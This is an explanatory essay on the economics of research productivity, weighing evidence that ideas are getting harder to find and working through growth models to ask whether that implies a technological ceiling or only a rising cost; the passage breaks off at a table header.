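# Whether harder-to-find ideas imply a capability ceiling or only a rising cost

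## The question and the evidence that new ideas cost more

Economists use "research productivity" to mean how much technical progress a given amount of research produces. In the United States it has fallen steeply since the 1930s. Chipmakers employed many times more researchers in 2014 than in 1971, but their chips improved by roughly the same percentage each year. Research productivity has mostly fallen in crop breeding, drug discovery and the economy as a whole too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) concluded that they are, and its title gave the pattern its popular name.

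People disagree about what this pattern implies. Some think discovery is nearing a limit because earlier generations made the easy discoveries and few remain, so a very capable AI set to work on science would soon face the same shortage that human scientists face. Others think each further step takes more research than the last but remains possible for anyone who can supply enough of it. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this second reading to AI before questioning the finding itself. It argues that if Bloom and his co-authors are right, the main constraint on productivity growth is the lower gain per researcher, and the remedy is simply to add more and perhaps better researchers.

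### Four claims that sound alike

Part of the trouble is that "ideas are getting harder to find" can stand for any of these:

1. Each researcher adds less to the growth rate than a researcher used to.
2. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, growth would slow.
3. Growth is slowing even though the number of researchers keeps rising.
4. There is a level of technology that no amount of research can pass.

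Growth per researcher can fall whether or not a technology has a ceiling, as two made-up examples show. Suppose a technology starts at level 1 and a team of constant size raises it by 1 every year. It grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second, 33% in the third and 1% in the hundredth. The growth rate per researcher has fallen a hundredfold, but the level will eventually pass any number. Now suppose the team adds one half in the first year and half as much each year after that, so that the level goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875. Growth falls here too, from 50% to 17% to 7%, but the level never reaches 2.

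The *technology level*, written A, is whatever measure of quality suits the case, such as transistors per chip or bushels per acre. For a whole economy, the usual measure is *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country has the same workers and machines as last year and produces 2% more, its TFP has risen 2%. Economists use TFP as a stand-in for technology, but it is a residual, so it also reflects anything else that changes output without changing the inputs, such as new regulation or good firms losing ground to bad ones.

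*Research effort*, written S, is the effective number of researchers, which economists usually get by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A country that spends $200 billion on research when a skilled worker earns $100,000 has two million effective researchers. If spending and wages both double, it still has two million, so pay rises do not pass for extra science. Research productivity is then the growth rate of the technology divided by the effort:

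$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{S}$$

### What Bloom and colleagues measured

The definition can be rearranged so that growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. This is true by definition, but it becomes a hypothesis if research productivity is assumed to be constant, as it has been in many growth models since Paul Romer's of 1990. Under that assumption, a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth for ever, and a permanent government subsidy for research permanently raises the growth rate. The study tests this assumption wherever good data were available for both sides of the equation.

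In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) began with the whole American economy. They compared each decade's average growth in total factor productivity (TFP) with investment in "intellectual property products", a national accounts category that is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, music, books and films. From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year.

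Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from rising research effort, not slower progress. Effort grew 23-fold, while TFP growth fell by a factor of 41/23, or about 1.8, which is slightly less than half. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because effort rose. According to Bloom and colleagues, the United States must double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth where it is. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017), Bloom said the country had roughly maintained growth only by adding more and more scientists.

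An economy-wide figure can mislead, though. As an economy gets bigger it may spread its researchers over more products, so that the number of researchers per product, and the progress per product, hold steady while the totals diverge. Several theorists made this argument in the late 1990s to rescue the assumption of constant research productivity, and it is the reason most of the study looks inside particular lines of work. (The opposite worry is that every product line runs dry but new lines keep arriving, steam and then electricity and then the semiconductor. If new lines made up the loss, research productivity for the whole economy would have held up, and it did not.)

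The clearest example is computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This doubling, known as Moore's law, has happened about every two years for nearly half a century, a steady growth rate of around 35% a year. To measure the research effort behind it, the study collected the research spending of more than 35 multinational companies and used each company's share of semiconductor patents to estimate how much of that spending went into chips.

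For crops, progress is measured by average yields on American farms, and research effort by public and private spending on raising each crop's yield. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, according to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the online appendix to the published article. Research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

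Research productivity has fallen less steadily in medicine. The appendix counts new molecular entities, which are drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration that are not variants of existing ones. The yearly number shows little trend from 1970 onwards, while research effort at drug companies rose ninefold. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of 5 by 2014. Because a count of drugs doesn't measure how good each drug is, the study also compares falls in deaths from particular diseases with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on them. For cancer, research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, which suggests that ideas in a field may get easier to find for a while before they get harder.

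The study also looks at listed companies, using growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker as a proxy for new ideas. Each is a poor proxy on its own, since a firm can grow for many reasons, and the sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. But the measured falls in research productivity are large. Among the 469 firms followed across three decades, research effort grew 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales, fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose at about 12% of these firms.

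The table below gives the average yearly change in research productivity in each case. Ranges appear where Bloom and colleagues used more than one measure of research or, for firms, more than one measure of growth.

| Case | Measure of progress | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | TFP growth | 1930s–2000s | −5.1% |
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
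| Corn | Growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| Soybeans | Growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% |
| Wheat | Growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% |
| Cotton | Growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% |
| New drugs | Approvals per year | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| All cancers | Fall in mortality | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% |
| Breast cancer | Fall in mortality | 1975–2006 | −6.1% to −10.1% |
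| Heart disease | Fall in mortality | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% |
| Listed firms | Growth in sales, value or staff | Three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% |

Research productivity rises on one measure of cotton research and barely changes on the broadest measure of cancer research. It falls on every other measure, in most cases fast enough to halve within about 20 years.

Research productivity still falls steeply when researchers are counted in other ways. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the graduate wage. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. The graduate wage would then understate the cost of a researcher of constant quality, and the study would have counted too many researchers in recent decades. When Bloom and colleagues added one percentage point a year to wage growth to check this, the economy-wide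 decline shrank from 5.1% a year to 4.1%, and the decline for chips from 6.8% to 5.8%. Dividing spending by income per person instead gave declines of 4.4% and 5.6%. Counting researchers in all the rich countries, because Americans use foreign ideas too, gave a decline about as large or larger.

The study is more tentative about the cause of the decline. It favours models in which each advance makes the next one harder, but it mentions other possible causes. Established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research that protects their market position without improving anything. Drug companies may increasingly repeat each other's failed research. Each generation of researchers also has more to learn before it can contribute. A falling ratio of growth to research effort is compatible with all of these explanations, but they have different implications for what an AI could do.

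### Harder by what yardstick?

The evidence so far measures progress in constant percentage improvements. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given proportion. They call this "just a convenient definition" and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

For chips, the measured change in research productivity depends heavily on the unit. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is about 21 doublings, or roughly a three-million-fold increase. In 2014 the industry was therefore adding around three million times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, with 18 times the researchers. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 when measured in percentage growth, but rose more than 160,000-fold when measured in transistors added.

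Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, raises the same doubt. It accepts that ideas have become harder to find under the paper's specification, but asks why that specification should be the benchmark. A decent answer is that percentages are the natural unit for questions about economic growth. Living standards have grown roughly exponentially for a century and a half, which is what growth models try to explain, and an extra thousand transistors matter a great deal on a chip with two thousand but not on a chip with a billion. Percentages are much less obviously the right unit for questions about limits, because a technology that improves by the same absolute amount every year, forever, shows falling research productivity by this measure from the first year.

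### Do patents tell a different story?

The study divides growth by the number of researchers and attributes any change in that ratio to how hard ideas are to find. It therefore counts problems in bringing ideas to market as problems in finding them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and tries to measure separately how much research it takes to produce an idea and how much growth an idea produces.

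They measure ideas by patents. They linked the US Census Bureau's records of private employers to American patents to build a panel of firms from 1977 to 2021. The panel reproduced the familiar divergence, with research spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed about flat. But across all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Citations per dollar also rose, as did "breakthrough" patents per dollar, which are patents whose text departs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The breakthrough measure surged during the computer and internet boom, then dropped, and ended only somewhat above where it began.

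Among listed companies alone, patents per research dollar fell. Bloom and colleagues drew their firm-level results from listed companies, but a sample of those companies misses a growing share of patenting. Manufacturers' share of firms' patents fell from more than 70% in the late 1970s to about 30% by the 2010s, as the share held by software, wholesale and professional-services firms grew.

The conflict between the two teams' results does not come from their different adjustments for inflation. Fort and colleagues deflate research spending by consumer prices instead of skilled wages. Skilled wages have risen faster than consumer prices, so deflating by wages would have shown slower growth in research input and a larger rise in patents per unit of input.

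They also estimated how a firm's patenting changes when it raises its research spending. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.6% more. These are correlations within firms over time, and good news at a firm could raise both spending and patents, though that effect would have to have grown steadily stronger over the decades to produce the trend.

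A third test supports their thesis less than its presentation suggests. Fort and colleagues examined whether firms in general patent less over time relative to their research inputs. They found a clear decline in only two of the 18 versions they ran, but one of those two, which relates ordinary patents to R&D spending, is the closest to the original question. In that version, they acknowledge, patenting grew substantially more slowly than research spending alone would predict.

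For the second half of the chain, they found that growth per patent had not fallen, even though patents have multiplied and growth has not. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the first five-year period and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. But from the early 1990s on, there was a decline in the growth that firms have in common after accounting for their own patents, size and age. Something other than the return on each firm's own patents was therefore holding back firms in general.

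In an essay in Asterisk magazine that relies on an April 2025 draft of this research, Tadepalli offers a possible explanation, which is that ideas have become harder to sell. Productivity across an economy depends on how good firms' methods are and on whether the firms with the best methods win customers. Tadepalli cites work by the economists Decker, Haltiwanger and others in which less productive American firms gained market share at the expense of more productive ones. The average patent's stock market value has also fallen. In the essay's farming example, if breeders kept producing better seed but farmers stopped buying it, yields would stagnate, and someone studying yields would wrongly conclude that breeders had run out of ideas.

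This criticism is fair for crops, because the yields are averages over real farms, which depend on weather, pests and what farmers choose to plant. It is much weaker for chips. The number of transistors on a chip is fixed when it leaves the factory, so failures of marketing or competition don't affect the measurement, yet research effort per doubling still rose 18-fold. Drug approvals also count new products directly, though they depend partly on the regulator, and they fell behind research spending by a factor of five. Tadepalli's explanation could account for a good share of the economy-wide slowdown without weakening the evidence from the case studies closest to engineering.

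### What a patent counts

The two studies may also contradict each other less than their titles do. It depends on what one patent represents.

Suppose 100 researchers add 100 patents to a stock of 1,000. Each produces one patent, and the stock grows 10%. Some decades later, 300 researchers add 450 patents to a stock of 10,000. Each now produces 1.5 patents, but the stock grows only 4.5%, and growth per researcher has fallen to less than a sixth of its earlier level. Patents per researcher can rise while research productivity falls if each patent adds a fixed amount to knowledge, but not if each improves technology by a fixed *percentage*. In the second case, the results of Fort and colleagues contradict the earlier study. They report that the growth rate of the national patent stock rose over the period, which counts against reconciling the two studies through the fixed-amount assumption.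 But research spending nearly tripled, so that growth rate would have had to nearly triple too for research productivity in the original sense to hold steady.

Nobody knows which kind of unit a patent is, and it probably varies. Firms keep many inventions as trade secrets, and patents differ hugely in value. What the patent office will grant has changed since 1977, as has what firms choose to protect. Citations and breakthrough scores help measure quality, and the firm-level link between patents and growth is evidence that patents have not become worthless, but patents still cover only part of what research produces. Fort and colleagues note that ideas outside the patent system might matter more for growth and might be the ones that have become harder to find. They also allow that the missing growth common to all firms could reflect weaker spillovers, meaning that firms gain less than they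 used to from other firms' ideas. That would still be a problem with ideas, but comparing a firm's patents with its own sales cannot detect it.

### Which claims the evidence reaches

The evidence is strongest for the claim that each researcher adds less to the growth rate than before. When growth is measured in percentage terms, this holds for the whole American economy and nearly every case measured. The patent evidence casts doubt on the cause of the decline but doesn't change the measured ratio of growth to research effort.

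Effort rose in almost all of these cases, so the claim that growth would slow if effort stayed fixed is inferred rather than observed. The ratio could be falling because technology has advanced or because researchers have become so numerous that they get in each other's way, and separating these causes requires a model. If crowding were the only cause, the ratio would stop falling once the number of researchers stopped growing.

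American TFP growth has slowed despite rising research effort, but weakened competition, the explanation given in Asterisk, is a plausible alternative to a shortage of ideas. Growth did not slow in the other two cases. Transistor counts on chips kept doubling on schedule up to 2014, and crop yields kept rising at a fairly steady rate of about 1.5% a year.

None of these data bear directly on whether there is a level that no research can pass. Both teams measured rates: growth per researcher, patents per dollar, and growth per patent. These rates can fall in the same way for decades whether a technology is heading for a ceiling or will keep improving forever at rising cost. A count of the ideas people have already found doesn't show how many are left.

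## Working out what rising difficulty does to the pace of progress

Falling research productivity can slow growth, stop it or do neither, depending on how many people continue to do research. Growth economists have an equation that connects these quantities and can be solved in a few lines of algebra. They developed it to fix an older equation that predicted far too much growth.

### Romer's equation and Jones's objection

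Romer (1990) set out to explain how research by private firms keeps an economy growing. His model counts technology as a number of designs for new goods, and it assumes that this number grows at a rate proportional to research effort:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S$$

The dot means change per year, so the left side is the growth rate of A. Research productivity, α, is constant in this model, so doubling research effort S doubles the growth rate.

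Romer's equation assumes that more researchers produce more designs, and that each researcher produces more when there are more earlier designs to learn from. He gives the example of two engineers with the same education who work a century apart. The later one produces more because she can draw on what others solved in between. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the equation also requires that doubling the stock of designs exactly doubles the number of new ones each researcher produces, however large the stock becomes. Romer admitted that he chose this form largely for convenience, and that it made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He wrote that whether research opportunities were petering out was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve, and that he knew of no recent evidence that they were.

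Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the study of falling research productivity, argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the growth record of the industrial countries contradicts Romer's equation. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, quotes the central figures in *Draft for comment*, an essay on what harder ideas imply for growth. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987. Under Romer's equation, that increase should have raised annual growth from 2% to about 10%, but no such rise occurred. Crawford also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's version of the calculation, which covers a longer period. In it, a 25-fold increase in researchers since 1930 should have raised annual growth from 2% to 50%.

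The mismatch also gets worse with time. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that Romer's equation implies that the growth rate itself rises exponentially if a fixed share of a steadily growing population does research.

### The repaired equation

Jones kept the link between researchers and growth but let it weaken as technology advances. In the notation of Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, with S again for research effort, the equation becomes:

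$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The *difficulty exponent* β sets how fast research productivity falls as the technology level rises. The *duplication exponent* λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, and when λ is below 1, it less than doubles it. Setting β to 0 and λ to 1 produces Romer's equation. Economists call models built on the new version *semi-endogenous* because research drives growth inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is usually set outside it.

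Multiplying both sides of the equation by A shows that the absolute gain per researcher each year is proportional to A raised to the power 1 − β. If β is positive but below 1, each researcher adds more in absolute terms as technology advances, but not enough to keep the percentage gain constant. If β is exactly 1, the absolute gain per researcher stays the same, and if β is above 1, it shrinks.

Bloom and colleagues estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the American economy, it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, and their summary gives 3.4. Their estimates for corn are 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research they count, and their estimates for listed firms range from about 1 to 2.

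These numbers explain why research productivity fell faster for chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chip technology had the lowest β of any case with a positive estimate. Demand for better chips kept attracting more researchers, their work took the technology through many doublings, and the small loss in research productivity at each doubling added up. A steep fall in research productivity can therefore be a sign that a technology has advanced a long way.

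### Adding up the research

With λ = 1 the equation has a simple solution. Moving all the A's to one side and summing over time gives:

$$A^{\beta} = A_0^{\beta} + \alpha\beta R$$

Here A₀ is the starting level and R is all the research done since the start, in researcher-years. The technology level depends only on this running total. Ten thousand researchers working for one year get as far as one thousand working for ten. (That ignores experiments that take a fixed time to run, and the equation does ignore them.)

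For a worked example, let β be 3, which is close to the estimate for the whole economy. Set today's technology level at 1 and today's growth at 1% a year, and count R in years of research at today's level of effort. The solution is then:

$$A^{3} = 1 + 0.03R$$

Doubling the technology level raises the left side to 8, which takes 233 years' worth of today's research. How many calendar years that takes depends on how the number of researchers changes. The table shows five possibilities.

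| Research effort | A after 100 years | A after 500 years | A after 1,000 years | Growth rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.59 | 2.52 | 3.14 | Falls towards zero |
| Grows 3% a year | 2.72 | 148 | about 22,000 | 1% a year |
| Grows 1% a year | 1.83 | 7.62 | 40.4 | 0.33% a year |
| Grows by the same number of researchers each year (3% of today's total) | 2.04 | 5.05 | 7.84 | Falls towards zero |
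| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.58 | 1.59 | Falls towards zero |

With constant research effort, the technology level grows roughly as the cube root of time. Growth drops from 1% a year to 0.25% after a century and to 0.03% after a millennium, and reaching ten times today's level takes 33,300 years. For most human purposes this is stagnation, but the level still eventually exceeds any given value, and hiring more researchers would get it there sooner.

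If effort grows at 3% a year, growth stays at 1% forever. In general, steady growth equals the growth rate of effort divided by β. Over the first hundred years, effort rises 20-fold and research productivity falls 20-fold. Bloom and colleagues found much the same pattern in the real economy. They compare it to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

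If research effort grows more slowly, the pace of progress depends on whether effort still grows by a constant percentage. If it grows by 1% a year, technology's growth settles at a third of a percent a year. If the world instead adds the same number of researchers every year, the percentage growth of both researchers and technology declines, although the level of technology keeps rising faster than it would with a constant workforce.

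When λ is below 1, the steady growth rate becomes λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β. A long stretch of steady growth therefore reveals only the ratio of the two exponents. Using measurements by Bloom and colleagues, Jones (2022) puts β at about 3 if λ is 1, and at about 2 if λ is three quarters. Crowding among researchers (λ) and the difficulty of the remaining ideas (β) look nearly the same in the data. But they would affect the results of a sudden large increase in effort differently, because crowding starts at once while difficulty builds up only as the technology advances.

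In the very long run, the share of people who do research can't keep rising, so research effort can grow only as fast as the population. An appendix to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses this to explain why growth has stayed within modest bounds. Biology limits how fast the population can grow, which under the equation also limits how fast technology can improve. With β at 3 and λ at 1, a population that could never grow faster than 3% a year could not sustain technological growth above 1% a year. This limits the rate of growth but not the level that technology can reach.

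### When the researchers run out

In the table's last row, the technology level approaches 1.59 but never passes it, even though the model contains no limit on ideas. This happens because the workforce shrinks by 1% a year, so all the research it will ever do adds up to 100 years' worth at today's rate. The constant workforce in the first row does that much research in a century, so its technology level reaches 1.59 in year 100 and keeps rising after that.

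Jones (2022) takes this case seriously because it may be where the world is heading. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, and the United Nations figures Jones uses put the average at 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy. To keep the model simple, Jones treats everyone as a part-time source of ideas, so research effort falls in step with the population. The technology level then settles at:

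$$A^{*} = A_0\left(1 + \frac{\beta g_0}{\lambda \eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In this formula, g₀ is today's growth rate and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1%, income per person ends up 60% to 90% above today's, depending on which pair of exponents is used. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet" because living standards stall while the population shrinks towards zero.

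The plateau also appears with Romer's equation, in which ideas never get harder to find. For the same growth and population figures, the final level is about 2.7 times today's. Rising difficulty lowers the plateau, but the falling supply of researchers causes it. Jones presents this as a possibility that deserves attention, not as a forecast, and mentions that artificial intelligence could raise the output of ideas enough for growth to continue with fewer people.

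Lost knowledge can also produce a plateau. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) add obsolescence to a semi-endogenous model, so that a fixed fraction of existing knowledge drops out of use each period. Suppose that today's researchers add 1.5% a year to technology and that 0.5% a year is lost. If effort stays constant and β is 3, the gains shrink until they only offset the losses, and technology settles at 1.44 times today's level. Doubling the number of researchers would raise that plateau to 1.82 times today's level, so it is not a ceiling if a ceiling means a level that no amount of research can pass.

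Le Van and colleagues also show that the stock of knowledge need not approach such a balance smoothly. If existing knowledge makes new discoveries hard enough, the stock can overshoot, shrink through obsolescence until discoveries become easier, and then overshoot again. They present the parameter values behind their more complex cycles as a theoretical stress test, so those values are not estimates for any real economy.

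### What each doubling costs

The solution also implies that each doubling of A takes 2 to the power β times as much research as the doubling before it. When β = 3, that is 8 times as much, so the first doubling in the worked example takes 233 years of research at today's level, the second about 1,870 and the third about 14,900.

At the β of 0.2 found for chips, each doubling costs only 1.15 times as much as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, raise the cost of a doubling to four times its starting level. At β = 3, the same ten doublings raise it about a billionfold. Over 21 doublings, the chip figure multiplies the cost by about 18, which matches the history it came from, as it should.

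So "each further improvement costs more" can describe anything from a nuisance to a near-prohibition. An industry whose revenues double every few years can easily absorb a 15% increase in cost from one doubling of A to the next. A fixed budget could not cover an eightfold increase many times over, and covering even a few would take a good deal of economic growth. The model puts no ceiling on A in either case, but when β is high, a finite budget can limit progress almost as much as a ceiling would.

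The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described this kind of slowdown in *Scientific Progress* (1978), more than a decade before Romer's paper. His law of logarithmic returns holds that the number of first-rate discoveries rises with the logarithm of the total resources spent on science. If the first tenfold increase in cumulative spending brings a hundred such discoveries, the next hundred require another tenfold increase. Major discoveries therefore become rarer over time under a constant budget, and keeping them at a steady pace requires exponential budget growth. Rescher expected science to slow as its resources stopped growing, but not to finish.

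Rescher's law and the semi-endogenous equation are closer than they look. Once a good deal of research has accumulated, taking logarithms of the solution gives:

$$\ln A \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\ln R + \text{constant}$$

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage. Under that definition, the logarithm of A is a count of ideas, and that count grows with the logarithm of cumulative research. Rescher ranked discoveries by their importance to science, while the economists measured effects on output, so the two counts may differ in practice. But both imply that discoveries become less frequent without ever stopping.

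### Harder ideas without stagnation

Crawford uses the same equation to argue for optimism. Growth depends both on how hard ideas are to find and on how many people look for them and how well, so we can tell little from a change in one factor without knowing the other. On this view, people who explain slow growth by saying that ideas are harder to find have considered only the first factor.

Crawford supports this with the historical record, in which growth has sped up over thousands of years. If difficulty were all that mattered, progress should have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries still to make. In *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* (2023), Crawford concludes that improvements in our ability to find ideas have generally outpaced the rising difficulty, and sees no reason for that to change in the foreseeable future. Crawford also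 objects to comparing ideas to low-hanging fruit, fished-out ponds and exhausted mines, because these are all physical resources, and forecasters have often been wrong about those running out. Crawford accepts, however, that a particular field can pass its peak.

The argument works against inferring stagnation from falling research productivity alone, but it is weaker as a prediction. In the equation, past acceleration came from a growing number of people, and Crawford notes that world population growth has been slowing for more than 50 years and that total population must eventually limit the number of researchers. Better tools could take over from larger numbers. Crawford lists spreadsheets, space telescopes and particle colliders among them, but doesn't estimate how much they contribute. The long acceleration also doesn't show whether there is a ceiling, because growth can speed up for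 a very long time while the limit is still far off.

Models in which a bigger economy spreads its researchers over more products were also meant to avoid the dependence on population. Growth in these models can continue with a constant population, but Jones (1998) shows that they avoid the dependence only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, growth accelerates with population, as in Romer's model. If it rises faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth. The falls in research productivity within single product lines are also evidence against these models.

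### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Measuring absolute gains instead of percentage gains reversed the conclusion about chips, and it changes the conclusion about corn too. In an OECD essay also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Matt Clancy notes that American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Because yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150 over that period, the annual percentage gain fell from 1.5% to 1%.

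When β is 1, the equation predicts that constant effort will produce constant absolute gains. That value is far below the 4.5 and 7.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for corn. The periods differ, and so does the research counted. Clancy's example uses agricultural research as a whole, which was flat, while Bloom and colleagues count research aimed at improving corn, which grew many times over. So even for corn, whose yield is easy to measure, the exponent depends a good deal on which research is included.

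The difficulty exponent also depends on how output is measured. If every ten doublings in the number of transistors on a chip made a computer only twice as useful, measuring progress by usefulness would raise the exponent for chips from 0.2 to 2, even though the industry's history would be unchanged. Other measures could lower the exponent. Clancy cites the engineer Henry Kressel's objection that shrinking transistors is only one way to improve a chip, and that progress in energy efficiency and other respects remains strong. It is therefore risky to compare the exponent for chips with the one for the whole economy as if both described the same kind of difficulty.

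Chess shows how arbitrary the scale for measuring progress can be. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds directly. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

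A team of constant size that adds 50 Elo points a year to a program would take it from 2,000 to 3,000 in 20 years. The yearly gain would fall from 2.5% of the rating to 1.7%, so research productivity computed from Elo would drop by a third. But research productivity computed from the odds would stay constant, because the odds would improve by 33% every year.

Taking logarithms can therefore reverse a conclusion that progress is slowing. It cannot create a ceiling, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm, although it may grow extremely slowly. Nor can it remove one, since the logarithm of a quantity with an upper limit can never exceed the logarithm of that limit.

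Other changes of scale do affect whether a ceiling appears. Odds of 9 to 1 mean winning 90% of decisive games, 99 to 1 means 99%, and 999 to 1 means 99.9%. The odds can rise without limit, but the percentage can't pass 100. Ord gives a similar example from engineering, in which the average time between a system's failures goes to infinity while its reliability rises only to 100%. A claim that a technology has a ceiling is therefore incomplete without the measure it applies to. No program can win more than 100% of its games, but we can't infer from that how much stronger the best program could become.

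### Why the equation has no ceiling

In the semi-endogenous model, enough research can achieve any level of technology. This follows from the assumption that research productivity is a power of A, the level of technology. Economists did not choose that form because of evidence about the far future, so the result is not an empirical finding.

Under any formula, the research needed to get from one technology level to another is the sum of the research needed for each small step between them. That sum is finite as long as research productivity stays above zero the whole way, as it always does under a power law. If β is 3, research productivity at a thousand times today's technology level is a billionth of today's, which is still above zero. Raising β to 10 or 100 would make progress require vastly more research but would not create a ceiling, so no estimate of β, however high, could be evidence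 for one.

A ceiling needs a formula in which research productivity reaches zero at some finite level K. One way to write it is:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

As A approaches K, the bracket goes to zero and extra researchers stop helping. The hypothetical team whose level went 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 followed a rule of this kind, covering half the remaining distance to 2 each year. Ord, who is modelling AI that speeds up AI research, says semi-endogenous models have no ceiling only because they use a simple power law, and that more flexible equations can easily level off. His example is the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens out.

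Romer had made the same kind of admission about his own equation. He added that assumptions about very large values of A hardly mattered for his question of what makes growth faster or slower, but they matter a great deal for a question about limits. If K were a thousand times today's technology level, the bracket would now equal 0.999, and an economy that would otherwise grow at 1% a year would grow at 0.999%.

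## Testing the record of discovery for a ceiling

The rate of progress alone is a poor guide to whether a technology has a ceiling. The historical record also includes how often someone beat the best existing method, and by how much. Using that information requires a model of where improvements come from, and a common one in growth economics treats research like a lottery.

### Research as repeated draws

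In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tries to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant for four decades while the number of researchers rose sixfold. In the model, each research attempt is a draw from a *search distribution*, the spread of quality among the ideas researchers could try. Producers use only the best idea found so far, so a draw earns a patent only if it beats that idea. Similarly, a plant breeder might test a thousand crosses and sell only the highest-yielding one.

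Suppose researchers have made n draws and are about to make one more. If every draw comes independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the newest draw is the best is therefore 1/(n + 1), or about 1/n when n is large, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The expected number of improvements is the sum of these chances. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), which uses an earlier version of the model, shows that for n draws the sum is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. The first thousand draws should produce about 7.5 improvements, and the next 999,000 only about 6.9.

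That is an average over everything that might have happened. Someone who knows how the first n draws turned out might be in a better position, because the best idea so far could be unusually good or unusually poor. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that the chance still falls in proportion to 1/n. Let Zₙ be the best of n draws, and let F̄(x) be the chance that a single draw exceeds x. Then F̄(Zₙ) is the chance that the next draw beats the current best, and for any m between 0 and n:

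$$\Pr\left[\,n\,\bar F(Z_n) \ge m\,\right] = \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^{n} \to e^{-m}$$

To see why, suppose a single draw exceeds some quality with chance m/n. The best of n independent draws falls short of that quality only if every draw does, which has probability (1 − m/n)ⁿ. This approaches e⁻ᵐ as n grows, so n times the chance that a new draw beats the current best approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. After a thousand draws, the chance of beating the best averages about one in a thousand, and about nine times out of ten it lies between 0.05 and 3 in a thousand.

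The proof requires a continuous distribution but not an unbounded one. Jones points out that it covers the uniform distribution, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and no value above 1 is possible. In this model, improvements therefore become rarer at the same pace whether or not the field has a ceiling. A scientist who observes that breakthroughs now take a hundred times as many attempts can infer how many attempts came before, but not how much improvement is left.

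### How much each improvement adds

The size of the improvements differs between the distributions. The exponential distribution in the table has an average of 1, so each extra unit of quality makes an idea about 2.7 times as rare. In the Pareto distribution with exponent 3, an idea twice as good is eight times as rare, at every level of quality.

| Search distribution | Expected best of 1,000 draws | Expected best of 1,000,000 draws | Average gain from the next improvement, starting from each level |
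|---|---|---|---|
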